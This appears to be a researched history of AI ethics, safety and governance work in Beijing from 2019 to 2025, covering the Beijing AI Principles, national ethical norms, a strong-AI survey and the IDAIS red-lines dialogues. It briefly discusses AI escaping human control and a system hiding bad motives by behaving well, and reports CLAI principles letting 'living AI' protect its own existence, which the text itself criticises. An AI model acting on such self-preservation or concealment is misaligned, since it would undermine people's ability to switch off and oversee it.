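# Beijing as a centre of AI ethics, safety and governance research, 2019 to 2025

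## The Beijing AI Principles and the people behind them, 2019

Beijing has many of China's leading universities, state laboratories and technology companies, and between 2019 and 2025 a small group of researchers there built several organisations that work on the ethics, safety and governance of artificial intelligence (AI). Ethics here means questions such as privacy, fairness and consent. Safety means keeping AI systems, including future ones more capable than people, reliable and under human control. Governance means the rules and institutions through which states, companies and scientists try to secure both. The organisations are formally separate, but the same people recur in them, especially Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Their history starts with fifteen principles that Zeng drafted and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) released in May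 2019.

### Research institutes and the state

The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a national research organisation under the State Council, China's cabinet. Zeng works at its Institute of Automation (CASIA). Tsinghua University and Peking University, also in Beijing, are the country's two most prestigious universities. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which is much younger than these three institutions, describes itself as a non-profit institute for long-term research on the fundamentals of AI. The city's science and technology commission and the government of Beijing's Haidian district launched it in November 2018. Deng (2018) reported in *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean of Beijing Academy* that the national science minister and the mayor attended the ceremony. BAAI's backers included the two universities, the Academy of Sciences and the companies Baidu,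 ByteDance, Megvii, Meituan and Xiaomi.

BAAI depends on the state for money and data. *AI Politics Is Local* (2020), from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, describes this dependence in BAAI's largest early programme, which planned to give stipends to 300 leading AI researchers over three years. According to BAAI's dean, recipients could pursue any project except those on a list that BAAI did not publish.

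Professors and company executives also advise the government. Ministries appoint them to expert committees, which draft guidance that the ministries then issue. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, by the Berlin think tank MERICS, calls the result a conversation among many parties within strict limits set by the party-state. Scholars have the most freedom on subjects where the leadership has not yet settled its view, as Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out, and in 2019 the risks of advanced AI were such a subject.

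### Zeng Yi and his centre at BAAI

Zeng was a laboratory researcher before he worked on ethics. He joined CASIA in 2012, according to the online encyclopedia Baidu Baike, and became deputy director of its centre for brain-inspired intelligence. In his research statement there, he observes that the human brain is the only known system that coordinates perception, reasoning, language and action and keeps working for decades. He concludes that modelling how the brain processes information is an important route to human-level AI and eventually beyond it, and adds that such work needs close attention to risk, safety and ethics. In 2018 he wrote a set of Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, which apply the idea of harmony in Chinese philosophy to relations between people and machines. The same year he began a fellowship at the Berggruen Institute's China centre at Peking University,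 where his project was to survey AI principles around the world.

News reports often give Zeng the wrong post. *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), a report on the release by the state news agency Xinhua, calls him "BAAI director", but he directed one research centre inside BAAI. BAAI's head at the time was its first dean, Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University.

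Sources differ on that centre's name. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Responsible Facial Recognition and Beyond*, called it the Research Center for AI Ethics and Safety, and DigiChina used practically the same name in January 2020, so this is the right name for the period. A later profile at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence has "AI Ethics and Sustainable Development", which matches the Chinese name in Baidu Baike and suggests that BAAI renamed the centre. The Berggruen Institute's profile, *Yi Zeng*, has "AI Ethics and Governance", probably through confusion with a separate centre that Zeng directs at CASIA.

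### Comparing 27 sets of principles

By late 2018 companies, governments and professional societies had published dozens of lists of AI principles. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) collected 27 of them, thirteen from academia and non-profit groups, four from public bodies and ten from companies. Zeng's own harmonious principles were the only Chinese entry. A research centre of China's science ministry supported the work.

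The method was a word count with one refinement. The three researchers chose ten topics: humanity, collaboration, sharing, fairness, transparency, privacy, security, safety, accountability, and a last one that joined artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks) with superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses them. For each topic they picked keywords by hand. Because two authors may use different words for one idea, they then widened the lists with word2vec, a technique that turns every word into a vector, a long row of numbers, according to the company the word keeps in a large body of text. Words with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The measure of likeness is the cosine of the angle between them:

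cos θ = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A value near 1 means that the words are closely related. The researchers ranked candidate words by this score and kept only those above the first word that was clearly off topic. For "fairness", this added "fair", "fairer", "unfair" and "unfairness". They counted a set of principles as covering a topic if it contained any word on that topic's list, and measured its coverage as the share of the ten topics it covered.

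Companies wrote more about collaboration and less about privacy and security, which Zeng and his co-authors attributed to commercial sensitivity. Governments mentioned accountability significantly less often than academic authors did, but this result deserves little weight because it rests on four government documents, two from the same Japanese ministry and none from China. Most of the 27 sets did not cover AGI or superintelligence, and this finding mattered most for what came next.

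One set touched all ten topics, but the paper still judged no set complete because the ten topics did not capture everything in the texts. The Montreal Declaration extended concern to every creature able to feel. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence wrote of AI as a possible "quasi-member of society", while the engineering association IEEE wanted AI always subordinate to human judgment. Ambiguous words also distorted the count, since "race" means rivalry between nations in one text and ethnicity in another. Zeng and colleagues concluded that people should link the sets in one comprehensive framework instead of adopting any single one. They offered no way to decide between sets that contradict each other, as the Japanese and IEEE texts come close to doing. Their more definite advice was that academia and industry should take safety more seriously, that people who write principles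 should plan for AGI and superintelligence, and that "human-centered" design should give way to a harmony that includes future AI.

### The fifteen principles

The Beijing AI Principles included all three pieces of advice. BAAI released them on 25 May 2019, the date given in its own account and in Xinhua's report the next day. Several other sources, including the German journal reprint *Beijing AI Principles* (2019), give 28 May. The web version of China Daily's news story, *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019), is also dated 28 May, but its text gives the launch date as 25 May.

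The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* has three parts. The first contains seven principles for research and development: Do Good, For Humanity, Be Responsible, Control Risks, Be Ethical, Be Diverse and Inclusive, and Open and Share. Most of these are typical of such lists at the time. "For Humanity" covers privacy, dignity, freedom and rights; "Be Ethical" covers bias, transparency and auditability; "Open and Share" favours open platforms to guard against data monopolies. Three more principles address use. Users should understand a system well enough not to misuse it, and the people it affects should give informed consent, be able to withdraw their data, and receive training to help them adapt. The last five principles concern governance: Optimizing Employment, Harmony and Cooperation, Adaptation and Moderation, Subdivision and Implementation,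 and Long-term Planning.

Under "Control Risks", Zeng asked for continuous efforts to improve the "maturity, robustness, reliability, and controllability" of AI systems. He named three things to protect: the data, the system itself and its surroundings. For a self-driving car, that would mean that nobody steals the passengers' records or hijacks the software, and that the car does not hit a pedestrian. This sensible division treats control of the machine as equal in importance to data security. But a developer can meet the principle just by trying, because Zeng set no test that a system must pass and no level of risk at which work should stop.

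"Harmony and Cooperation" calls for governance that crosses disciplines, organisations and borders, partly to avoid a "malicious AI race". Zeng did not define "malicious", but the word presumably excludes ordinary competition. A drafter at BAAI could hardly have condemned all racing, because the national plan of 2017 aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Beijing's leaders set up BAAI to help carry out that plan. The principle ends with a "philosophy of 'Optimizing Symbiosis'". Danit Gal, writing for the British foundation Nesta, reports Zeng's explanation that in Chinese philosophy harmony means that forms of life evolve together and not in competition, an idea he applies to people and machines. MERICS instead sees a political project in such language, with "harmony" and the "community of common destiny" serving the stability of the regime. The second phrase,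 which appears in the preamble, is indeed an official slogan, but harmony between people and machines was already the theme of Zeng's own 2018 principles and reads more like a personal conviction that happened to suit the official vocabulary.

"Long-term Planning" encourages continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence, along with "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial. This filled the gap that Zeng had found in other people's lists. Huang Tiejun, one of BAAI's leaders, had written in 2015 about a machine "superbrain" that might overtake humanity, and had admitted that it could bring "angels or devils". The news site TechNode found the Beijing text bland on the surface but more substantial than the principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had issued three days earlier, partly because the Beijing text mentioned superintelligence. The principle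 contains nothing like the red lines for dangerous AI that scientists would discuss at a later meeting in which BAAI took part.

Peking University, Tsinghua, CASIA and the Academy's Institute of Computing Technology endorsed the principles on the day of release. So did an industry alliance whose members include Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The endorsements were not binding. The text describes the principles as "an initiative", and the State Council neither wrote nor endorsed them. The text also assigned no one to check what the signatories did afterwards.

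### The national committee's version

Three weeks later, on 17 June 2019, a committee of seven experts under the Ministry of Science and Technology issued eight national Governance Principles. Two years later, MERICS called them the most official statement of China's approach to AI ethics up to then. New America's *Translation* (2019) lists the committee's members. The chairman was Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who would soon head that university's new institute for international AI governance. BAAI's chief ethicist, Zeng, and its dean, Huang Tiejun, were both members, though the list identifies Huang only by his post at Peking University. Another member, Yin Qi, came from the facial recognition company Megvii, one of BAAI's founding backers.

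| | Beijing AI Principles | National Governance Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI | Research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence | Research on risks from "increasingly advanced AI" |
| Rivalry | Warning against a "malicious AI race" | Open collaboration, with respect for each country's own practices |
| People and machines | "Optimizing Symbiosis" | "Human-machine harmony" |
| Privacy | Part of wider principles on humanity and consent | A principle of its own |
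| Responsibility | Developers should weigh and reduce risks | A mechanism to divide responsibility among developers, users and beneficiaries |
| Employment | A principle of its own | No mention |

The national text is more cautious than Beijing's about the far future and more concrete about who is responsible for harm. It also makes "safeguarding societal security" a premise of AI development, a phrase that MERICS takes to mean stability as the Communist Party defines it. The two texts were probably developed in parallel, since the science minister had said in May that the committee was already drafting and Zeng worked on both, so their similarity does not prove that Beijing's text shaped the national one.

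### Surveillance and enforcement

The principles drew immediate criticism. TechNode's commentary granted that the drafters had probably written in good faith, but found the principles hard to take seriously given the government's camera networks and its use of AI to single out ethnic minorities. It cited a 2018 paper, with funding from China's national science foundation, on models that identify a person's ethnicity. MERICS later described in detail how police used AI to track Uyghurs in Xinjiang, where the authorities were holding at least a million Muslims in camps, and linked Megvii and several other companies to software for tracking minorities. In October 2019 the United States put Megvii on its trade blacklist, along with 27 other Chinese entities that it accused of taking part in the repression, as reported in Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses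 in Xinjiang*. Megvii had helped to found BAAI and shared a laboratory with it, yet was selling the kind of product that the principle "For Humanity" would seem to rule out.

The lack of enforcement made this worse, although TechNode made the same complaint about every set of AI principles published by then. Megvii was one of the few Chinese companies to create an ethics committee, but according to MERICS, one of the outside members it listed said he had never joined.

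Zeng's group gave its fullest answer in its paper on facial recognition. They described a leak at the Shenzhen company SenseNets that exposed more than 2.5 million records, and a trial by police in South Wales in which 2,297 of 2,470 matches were wrong. They warned that badly deployed surveillance may infringe on freedom and invite abuse. They also showed that banning only facial recognition would leave much of the problem unsolved, because software can infer sex or ethnicity from a person's walk and sex from a fingerprint.

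The paper concludes that facial and emotion recognition in classrooms "should not be supported". A Chinese university had brought in facial recognition to monitor attendance and behaviour, and a photograph of a Megvii demonstration, in which software counted how often pupils raised their hands or slumped on their desks, had caused an outcry online. The paper argues that feelings are too complex to read from points on a face, that teachers would come to watch statistics instead of children, and that pupils would learn to perform for the camera. It also quotes Confucius's rule against doing to others what one would not want done to oneself. Megvii, whose product the paper was criticising, was one of BAAI's backers. But the criticism carried little risk by then, because the education ministry had already urged schools to be careful, as Xu (2019) reported in early September in *Chinese Ministry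 Recommends Caution After Facial Recognition Enters Classrooms*.

The paper's remedies are mostly technical: more accurate and fairer models with a person making the final decision, better data protection, learning from encrypted data, and outside risk assessment. One remedy concerns people who withdraw consent. Removing what a trained model has already learned from their photographs is harder than deleting the photographs from a database.

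None of this addresses the main objection. The paper lists the tracking of criminals, fugitives and jaywalkers among the technology's benefits. Its examples of police error are British and American, and it never discusses Xinjiang. Its remedies would not help there either, because a fairer and more accurate system would identify Uyghurs more reliably. The harm comes from what the police want the system to do, so only a limit on the police could prevent it. This omission does not show that Zeng approved, because, as Logogram observes, Chinese experts who know the system generally avoid public statements that conflict with party guidelines. But it does show that while the group could object to a company, a school or a careless design, it did not criticise the security services.

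Binding rules came later, from ministries. CSET's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), a Georgetown University translation, sets out rules, in force since June 2025, that require apps and websites to offer an alternative to facial recognition for proving one's identity. The police ministry approved the rules, which exempt research and the training of algorithms. MERICS had traced earlier limits on facial recognition to angry consumers and to lawsuits, beginning with one man's case against a wildlife park in Hangzhou, so Zeng's paper was at most one influence among several. In April 2026, Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) reported that ten government agencies had issued trial measures on ethics review. The draft of those measures requires companies and universities that develop AI to set up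 or hire a review committee, which must confirm that their technology endangers no one's life. According to the summary accompanying CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, the committee must also confirm that the technology does not undermine the "Communist Party-led social order".

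## New centres and early research on advanced AI, 2020 to 2022

Xue Lan, the Tsinghua professor who chaired the national committee on AI governance, began heading his own institute in 2020. By the end of 2022, Zeng was directing two centres in addition to his work at BAAI, and Beijing researchers had begun to study AI more capable than people, as the 2019 principles had recommended.

### Tsinghua's institute for AI governance

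Tsinghua University approved the Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) in April 2020, with Xue as its head. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, chairs its academic committee. I-AIIG says it researches the theory and policy of global AI governance. It hopes to raise Tsinghua's influence abroad and to give "intellectual support" for China's part in international rule-making.

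I-AIIG's most visible early work was a conference, held on 18 and 19 December 2020 with the support of the United Nations Development Programme. According to Tsinghua University (2020), the keynote speakers were a UN under-secretary-general, the head of the International Telecommunication Union and officials from the Chinese ministries of science, foreign affairs and industry. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, also spoke. I-AIIG's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum* reports 70 guests and more than 200 online participants, and mentions a white paper that followed during the G20 summit of 2021. The second forum, in December 2021, drew more than 500 participants and had speakers from 20 countries. The speakers and attendance show that Xue could bring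 ministries, UN agencies and foreign scientists together during a pandemic, but not that the meetings changed policy.

I-AIIG's honorary dean, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, is also the founding chairperson of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), and people easily confuse the two institutions. I-AIIG works on the governance of AI in general. CISS, the older of the two, dates from November 2018 and states that it serves China's foreign policy and national security. It has held talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution in Washington since October 2019.

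### Zeng's two centres

Zeng's International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance is part of CASIA, and its founding date is uncertain. In spring 2020 its website belonged to a joint British and Chinese initiative, the "China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance". The present name appears in its *Cross-Cultural Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the announcement of a workshop it organised in 2021 with Cambridge and Tsinghua. Zeng also founded the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence (CLAI) to study the distant future of AI. It existed by December 2022, when he co-chaired the third workshop in that series and the Beijing organisers introduced him as director of CLAI. On the British side, CSER's *The 3rd International Workshop on Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance* (2023) listed his affiliation as BAAI.

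The two centres are practically one group. The research fellows listed in the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Team* all work at CASIA, and they include Lu Enmeng and Sun Kang, who are also senior fellows at CLAI. The CASIA ethics centre also has collaborating fellows from Cambridge, Munich, Eindhoven and Pretoria, and it publishes CLAI's work alongside its own on its website. Their subjects differ somewhat. The CASIA ethics centre has mostly written principles for particular uses of AI, such as products for children (2020), brain-computer interfaces (2021) and climate and wildlife protection (2022), while CLAI deals with AGI and superintelligence.

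Zeng also advised two UN agencies. *Ethical Principles, Norms and Specifications*, from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, lists him as a member of the expert group behind UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which all 193 member states adopted in November 2021. He sat on a similar group at the World Health Organization (WHO), which issued advice in 2020 on using phones to trace the contacts of COVID-19 patients and guidance in 2021 on AI in health care. Because both groups were committees, his own contribution to the wording is unknown.

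Zeng's own talks were sometimes sharper than committee texts. *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, his slides from late 2020, discussed China's food-delivery riders. When some riders delivered faster, dispatch software set the same pace for everyone and fined those who fell behind, so riders broke traffic rules and risked their lives. Zeng objected that the software has no idea what it means to kill someone. He cited press reports on companies including Meituan, a founding backer of BAAI.

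### The paper with Cambridge

Zeng's partnership with Cambridge goes back to a July 2019 workshop where British, Chinese and Japanese scholars discussed why researchers in East Asia and the West distrust one another. In the resulting paper, *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, including Zeng, argued that misunderstanding causes more of this distrust than people suppose, and conflicting values less.

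One of their examples is a word in China's 2017 national AI plan. They read the Chinese text as setting the goal of becoming "a primary" centre of AI innovation by 2030, but some English versions have "the world's primary AI innovation center". Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google's parent company, told an audience that China would dominate the industries of AI by 2030, citing the Chinese government. Another example is social credit, a patchwork of separate schemes that many Westerners imagine as one score for each of 1.4 billion citizens. Chinese scholars at the workshop admitted that people in China, for their part, often take the United States for the whole of the West. Language barriers, distance and visa requirements make these misunderstandings harder to correct.

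The remedies are modest: joint research projects, good translations of important documents, conferences that alternate between continents, and exchanges for doctoral students and young researchers. The co-authors base them on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an "overlapping consensus", in which different cultures support the same rule for different reasons. For instance, Buddhist and Western thinkers disagree about what a person is, but both can defend human rights. Critics have objected that such rules may have too little content to mean anything. The reply is that a rule is sturdier when it has several independent justifications. This is convincing for a ban on a type of weapon, since everyone can see what the ban forbids, but less convincing for "fairness" or "privacy", because people disagree again once they have to apply the word.

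ÓhÉigeartaigh and his co-authors concede that they leave power and political tension largely unexamined. They also raise a problem that they do not solve. If the safety of a superintelligent system depended on building human values into it, the world would urgently need a consensus on those values, but their approach was meant to work without that kind of agreement.

In one sentence, the paper lists the tracking of Uyghurs among the contentious uses of AI that may add to mistrust, alongside American software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The two lead authors were at Cambridge, but Zeng was a co-author, and he had never mentioned Xinjiang in his earlier work on facial recognition.

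### A Peking University paper on AGI

CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* found that Chinese work on AGI is most concentrated in the Beijing area. Seven computer scientists at Peking University, including Gao Wen and BAAI's Huang Tiejun, wrote an early study of AGI's dangers, *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the paper through a project on national strategy for AI security. The researchers knew the Western debate well, and cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", an influential American list of research problems.

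They trace the danger to three sources: people cannot follow how a model reaches its results, algorithms and hardware may fail, and a conscious system may escape control. They propose judging how dangerous a system is by examining its ability, motivation and behaviour. Separating ability from motivation is useful because two equally able systems can have very different aims. Behaviour is the easiest of the three to observe, but a system with bad motives might behave well for as long as that suited it. Assessing its motives directly would require looking inside the model, which is difficult if people cannot follow how it reaches its results.

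The countermeasures cover two stages. During research, developers should verify the underlying theory, make models interpretable, strictly limit an AGI's basic values and agree on technical standards. Once the technology is in use, they should guard against human misuse and error, select the system's motivations and give it human values. The paper also recommends international cooperation and more trained specialists.

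Logogram finds these ideas close to those of Western researchers but often confused. The seven scientists use "consciousness" to mean both the ability to learn how to learn, which they want an AGI to have, and the quality that lets a machine evade human control. They recommend evolutionary algorithms, which improve programs by variation and selection, as a feasible way to instil human values, but then write that this would be extremely difficult and that only a full emulation of the brain would work. This criticism is fair. The paper gave Chinese engineers and officials a list of problems but very little that anyone could have built.

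### Human control in the Ethical Norms

On 25 September 2021 the national committee, which included Zeng, published its Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence. They contain six basic requirements (human welfare, fairness, privacy and security, controllability, accountability and ethical education) and 18 more specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI.

The article on controllability is the strictest. According to the translation in CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), people must keep the right to refuse an AI service, and to withdraw from it or terminate the system's operation at any time. The committee also wrote, "Ensure that AI is always under human control." This is a stronger requirement than the one in the Beijing AI Principles, where Zeng had asked developers only for continuous efforts to make AI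 more controllable.

It had no means of securing that result. CSET's translators note that the text contains no enforcement method or punishments, and the OECD lists it as non-binding. The committee also did not explain how people could be sure of stopping a system more capable than themselves, the problem Huang and his colleagues had raised that June.

### The strong AI survey

While the committee was at work, Zeng and Sun Kang asked people in China whether strong AI, by which they meant both AGI and superintelligence, should exist at all. From 18 May to 14 July 2021 they received 1,049 questionnaires, of which they kept 1,032. The respondents included 63 invited experts who held honours from BAAI or from one of three Chinese professional societies. Zeng and Sun published the results as *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* in March 2023, after ChatGPT had made the subject familiar.

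| Share agreeing | All respondents | Invited experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI should be developed | 77.13% | 79.03% |
| Strong AI poses an existential risk | 68.41% | 72.13% |
| Strong AI can live in harmony with people | about 69% | 69.35% |
| People are willing to live in harmony with strong AI | about 69% | 75.81% |

The percentages for all respondents correspond to 796 people who wanted strong AI to be built and 706 who thought it an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. Since the sample was 1,032 people, at least 45% of them (796 + 706 − 1,032 = 470) must have held both views.

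This result has several possible explanations. The question about risk did not measure likelihood, so a respondent who put the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred could answer yes as truthfully as one who expected it. The definition of strong AI also covered both machines as capable as people and far more capable ones, and a respondent might welcome the first but fear the second. Many respondents hoped for higher productivity, relief from dangerous work and help against natural disasters, and most thought strong AI was at least a decade away, which would leave time to prepare. Zeng and Sun take roughly this view, and argue for starting on the ethical problems now because nobody can guarantee that solutions will be ready when strong AI arrives.

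They go too far when they use the survey to argue against a ban on strong AI, writing that preventing it would not fit the views of the majority, because their sample cannot represent China, or even Chinese scientists. They shared the online questionnaire on their own feeds and in groups of friends on WeChat, China's main messaging app, so it reached people close to a laboratory that builds brain-inspired AI. AI scholars made up 14.15% of respondents and AI developers 14.73%, while the largest group, at 38.47%, had other occupations. Support for developing strong AI was lowest among scholars in the humanities and social sciences, at 63.64%, but that is only 35 people out of 55.

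The differences between the experts and everyone else are also too small to interpret. Some experts skipped questions, and the figure of 79.03% matches 49 out of 62. If they had answered like the whole sample, the number would have been 48. Zeng and Sun call the experts "clearly higher" than average in believing that people are willing to live in harmony with strong AI, but the gap is about four people. The survey does show that about 44 of these senior scientists agreed in 2021 that strong AI poses a risk to human existence, at a time when few people in China discussed the subject publicly.

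The survey's figures on timing need the most care. The usable finding is that 2050 was the most popular single answer for when strong AI would arrive, followed by "after 2120". Zeng and Sun also report that "around 90%" of participants expected strong AI by some date up to and including "after 2120". They compare this with a foreign survey in which, as they describe it, 90% of AI scholars expected it by about 2109, and they infer that Chinese scholars may expect it somewhat later. But "after 2120" is open-ended, so the 90% figure gives no date to compare with 2109. The exact figure, 89.08%, appears to include everybody who chose any answer except "never", which makes it a measure of how many people think strong AI will come eventually. Even that measure is doubtful, because 87.88% of AI specialists chose a date although only a little over 76% had agreed that strong AI is possible. About one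 in ten therefore seems to have given a date for something they did not believe could happen.

Only the experts were asked which animal's level autonomous AI would reach, at most, by 2030. Of the 62 who answered, 13 chose the fruit fly, 10 the rat and 3 the human being, while 17 thought there would be no autonomous AI by then.

Later evidence on Chinese opinion is better, but it covers AI in general rather than superintelligence. Nick Corvino and Boshen Li surveyed students at elite Chinese universities for the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* (2024), and 80% agreed that AI will do more good than harm. That fits the hopeful part of the 2021 results.

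### Harmonious symbiosis

The two survey questions about harmony came from Zeng's philosophy, the "optimizing symbiosis" of the Beijing AI Principles. He argues that people in most Western countries see AI as a tool or as a competitor and possible enemy, and he wants them to see it as a future partner. His goal is a society where people, animals, plants and intelligent machines live together to the benefit of all.

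Zeng traces the idea to Confucian harmony in the family and the state, and sees similar ideas in the Japanese *wa* and the African philosophy of Ubuntu, "I am because we are". His *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI* offers three models for the character of a future AGI: the Confucian *junzi* (an exemplary person), the Taoist *zhenren* (a person of pure soul) and the Buddhist *juezhe* (one who has awakened). He also draws on Wang Yangming, a Confucian philosopher who died in 1529. Wang taught that people have an innate knowledge of good and evil and that knowing and acting are one.

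Zeng turns this into an engineering programme. He considers giving a machine a list of human values a passive method. He would rather have it develop a sense of self, learn to tell itself from others, understand what they think, share what they feel and finally help them without being asked. His laboratory has built small parts of this, including a robot that recognises itself in a mirror, and he describes the laboratory's work on altruism as "very initial".

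CLAI drafted rules for such a society in *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI*, which the CASIA ethics centre published in January 2023. The principles treat present-day AI as lifeless and existing only to serve, but they treat AGI and superintelligence as alive. Living AI must not harm people, must respect privacy and obey the law, and may protect its own existence as long as this endangers no one else's. People should respect the dignity and autonomy of these machines, treat them as they would wish to be treated, and not threaten the survival of AGI as a group for humanity's benefit unless AGI poses "an extreme existential risk".

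CLAI relies heavily on a one-sentence argument that superintelligence will by definition surpass people in every cognitive ability, and so will probably surpass them in empathy and altruism too. This confuses understanding people's feelings with caring about them. A fraudster may read a victim's feelings perfectly and use that understanding to steal. Huang, Gao and their co-authors had separated ability from motivation in their assessment scheme for this kind of case, and CLAI does not show why great ability should bring good motives.

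CLAI also does not explain how anyone would discover that a machine is alive. When the interests of people and machines conflict, both sides should reconcile them through "empathy and altruism", but CLAI proposes no court or other body to settle the conflict if that fails, or to judge when a risk has become extreme. It is also unclear how CLAI fits with the Ethical Norms. Zeng is an author of both texts, yet the Ethical Norms give people the right to switch off any AI at any time, while under CLAI they should respect the life of some. He may have meant the Ethical Norms for today's lifeless systems, but the committee wrote "always". His slides add that human values must adapt to the new society, but do not explain which values should change.

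Zeng later accepted that harmony needs a safeguard. In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, Zeng, Guan and colleagues describe two approaches to advanced AI: symbiosis, which starts from trust, and prevention, which starts from distrust. They argue that empathy and good values are internal mechanisms that can fail, so people also need external prohibitions that hold when a machine turns out not to be virtuous.

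## Beijing researchers in international dialogues, from 2023

In March 2024 Chinese and foreign scientists met in Beijing and agreed on five "red lines" for AI, things that no AI system should be able or allowed to do. Over the previous ten months, Zeng and several colleagues at Tsinghua and BAAI had signed increasingly specific warnings about advanced AI.

### From the extinction statement to Bletchley

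In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* for experts to sign. It ranks the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among more than 370 signatories. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) named Zeng and two Tsinghua scientists, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan Xianyuan, as signatories. The statement's list of signatories now also includes Zhang Jianyi of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute, so at least four people working in Beijing have signed.

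The sentence gives no probability, date or remedy, which made it easy to sign. A few days later, Zeng (2023) called for stress tests of AI systems and a Global AI Safety Committee open to every country in *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI*.

On 18 July 2023 the UN Security Council held its first debate on AI. It heard from two outside experts, Zeng and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic. Zeng offered his "personal view", according to the verbatim record of the Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), and China's ambassador spoke separately.

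Zeng told the Council that even the newest AI models only process information and have no real understanding, so nobody should trust them as responsible agents in making decisions. He called it misleading for chatbots to write "I think" when there is no "I" in the model. He wanted people to keep AI out of life-and-death decisions and negotiations between states, and to keep effective control of all AI-enabled weapons. He said effective control requires that a machine not overload its operator with information. He also said that people should always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

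He nevertheless warned that both present and future AI could cause human extinction. These claims are compatible because a system can exploit human weaknesses without knowing what death is, as the dispatch software in his earlier example did when it endangered delivery riders. He said that people had not yet given superintelligence "any practical reasons why it should protect humankind", and that finding a solution might take decades. This was gloomier than CLAI's hope, six months earlier, for an altruistic superintelligence. His tentative answer, still drawn from his philosophy of symbiosis, was that people may have to change how they treat one another, other species and the environment.

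Zeng asked the Council to consider a working group on AI for peace and security. Clark mainly argued that without reliable tests, governments could not hold companies to account and grand policy ideas would fail.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) dates the meeting to 18–20 October. The conveners were two Turing Award winners, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, along with Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Zeng and BAAI's chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, also signed the joint statement, which Russell's research centre, CHAI, published as *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

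The 19 signatories wrote that AI may pose an existential risk within decades. They asked governments to register the most capable models, including open-source copies, and to require independent audits. They also wanted red lines that, if crossed, would lead to the immediate shutdown of a system and all its copies, but did not yet say what the lines should be. Shutting down every copy of an open-source model would be very hard, because anyone may have downloaded it.

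Governments met at Bletchley Park in England at the beginning of November 2023. Britain invited China despite considerable controversy, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). China, the United States, Britain, 25 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could do serious and even catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States also announced the first two AI safety institutes, government bodies that would test advanced models. China's representative, Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, apparently did not refer to the declaration when he spoke on AI governance in Beijing the following March. *AI Safety in China #13*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety, connects this with China's general preference for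 talks led by the UN.

### The Beijing meeting of March 2024

BAAI was the local partner for the second IDAIS meeting, held on 10 and 11 March 2024 at the Aman Summer Palace, a Beijing hotel. The Safe AI Forum, then a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, organised it. Twenty-four people signed the resulting statement, 13 of whom worked in China, according to the affiliations listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. The 13 included three leaders of BAAI (Zhang Hongjiang, Huang Tiejun and its director, Wang Zhongyuan), Zeng, Yao, Xue Lan, Zhang Ya-Qin, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Yang Yaodong, who runs a laboratory on AI alignment at Peking University.

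The foreign signatories included Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner. The organisers list Hinton as a participant, but he probably did not travel to Beijing. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes a trip to Shanghai sixteen months later as apparently his first visit to China.

Two signatures from industry were more surprising. Zhang Peng heads Zhipu AI, which develops large models, and Li Hang leads research at ByteDance, one of BAAI's founding backers. According to Concordia AI, neither had previously expressed much concern about the risks of the most advanced AI. Concordia AI also notes that the statement does not commit their companies to anything.

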